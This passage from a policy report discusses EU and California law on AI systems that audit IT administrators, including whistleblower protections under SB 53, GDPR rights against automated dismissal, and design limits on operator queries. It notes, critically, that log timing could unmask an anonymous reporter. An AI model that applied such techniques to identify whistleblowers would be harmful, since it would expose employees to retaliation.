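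An amendment postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules will generally not apply to systems already in use by then until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to install an auditing system before that date.

The amendment also weakened employers' duty to make sure staff understand AI, which matters for the analysts who read alerts. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that employers once had to "ensure" that staff were sufficiently proficient in AI, and now only have to "support" improvement. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that the Act already contains little about workplaces. Since February 2025, a ban has applied to using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their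 faces or voices, with medical and safety exceptions. It does not cover a model that reads their messages.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already requires employers to have a lawful reason for collecting staff data, to tell staff what they collect, and to collect no more than the purpose requires. Article 22 limits when an employer can use automated processing alone to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as dismissals. This is allowed, for example, when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis at work because few employees feel free to refuse.

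### What California protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) protects some whistleblowers at companies that develop the most powerful models. Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An older state law protects all employees who report that the company has violated SB 53.

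SB 53's own protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, or to outside researchers and evaluators such as METR. If a leak-finding tool identified an employee as the source of a newspaper article, that employee would need some other protection.

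Some administrators may qualify for the broader protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that unauthorised access to model weights can count as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss, so a court might include anyone who works on information security. But the law excludes contractors. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that early drafts covered contractors and board members, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

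Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for safety reports. They must update the reporter every month and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. That exception is a useful model for routing an auditor's alerts about executives.

The channel may be less anonymous than it looks. The whistleblower section of SB 53 does not explicitly ban searching logs to identify a reporter. If a report arrives at 16:12 and quotes a file that twelve people have opened, an operator could check which of them had the reporting form open at 16:10. LawAI identifies a related gap in the section, which lets employees use the channel in good faith but protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. An employee without reasonable cause has no claim under the section if the company identifies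 and punishes them.

An employee who qualifies can sue. If they show that their report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines for breaking SB 53's other rules can reach $1 million.

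### What a wrongly accused administrator can demand

Suppose the auditing system had flagged the on-call mail engineer's copy of the billing file, automatically suspended her account, and led to her dismissal before anyone asked her about it. If she worked in the EU, she could request the personal data behind the accusation and have errors corrected. If the decision was solely automated, she could also give her side, demand that a person review the decision, and receive a meaningful explanation of the logic behind it.

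The company might reply that an analyst had approved the dismissal, so the decision was not solely automated. This defence is weaker if the analyst approves nearly everything. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, and a court might treat an auditing system's finding the same way. Her right to the data is limited, because the company can withhold details about other people, and national law may allow some secrecy during an investigation. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, she could request an explanation of the system's role even if a person made the final decision.

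In California she would probably have fewer options. Most private employers there can dismiss staff without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. From January 1, 2027, state privacy regulations will require companies to explain automated dismissal decisions on request, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement.

A company could easily do more for accused staff than the law requires. An accused engineer most needs the log entries, the stated reason for the alert, and the version of the model and instructions that produced it. She could then point to records that the model was not given. She could also ask the company to rerun the session under a colleague's name, to test whether the result changes.

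### Limits on queries and what they cost

A company can also restrict what operators can find out. Each restriction makes the auditor worse at catching thieves or slower to use, though often only slightly.

An organization could restrict the system to an approved list of questions, such as whether an administrator copied restricted data without a matching incident. Nobody could then ask it who had read the documents behind a newspaper story. However, the system would miss misconduct that nobody foresaw when writing the list. If the approved questions cover 80% of thefts and the model catches 90% of those, it catches 72% of all thefts instead of 90%, missing about two more in every ten. An independent panel could add questions when needed, but a theft might continue while the panel decides.

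The auditing model could read everything but give analysts only a short finding and the identifiers of the relevant entries. The text would stay sealed until a second person agreed to open it. This prevents casual browsing but makes mistakes harder to spot. An analyst who sees only "suspicious login after phone call" might blame the person who was tricked, as most of the models in Flynt's test did. A finding can also reveal a secret by itself, for example that someone has been writing to a lawyer.

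An auditor of administrators could leave out email and Slack and read only commands, access requests and incident records. It would still detect most unexplained copying, but it might miss two administrators who plan a theft in messages and then use commands that look routine. Leaving out the whistleblower form would weaken detection much less, because a thief gains little by sending stolen files to the company's own investigators.

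A tamper-evident log of every query could show who searched for what, about whom, and for what stated reason. It hides no evidence from the auditor, so it would have little or no direct effect on detection, although investigators may become reluctant to follow a hunch. If operators make a total of ten queries each working day and an outside reviewer spends five minutes on each, the review takes about 208 hours a year. The reviewer would have to check the stated reasons against other evidence, because the chief executive in the scenario would have entered "insider investigation" as the reason.

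The operators also must not have access to the query record. An administrator who could read it could learn with one search whether anyone suspected them, as Robert Hanssen tried to do.
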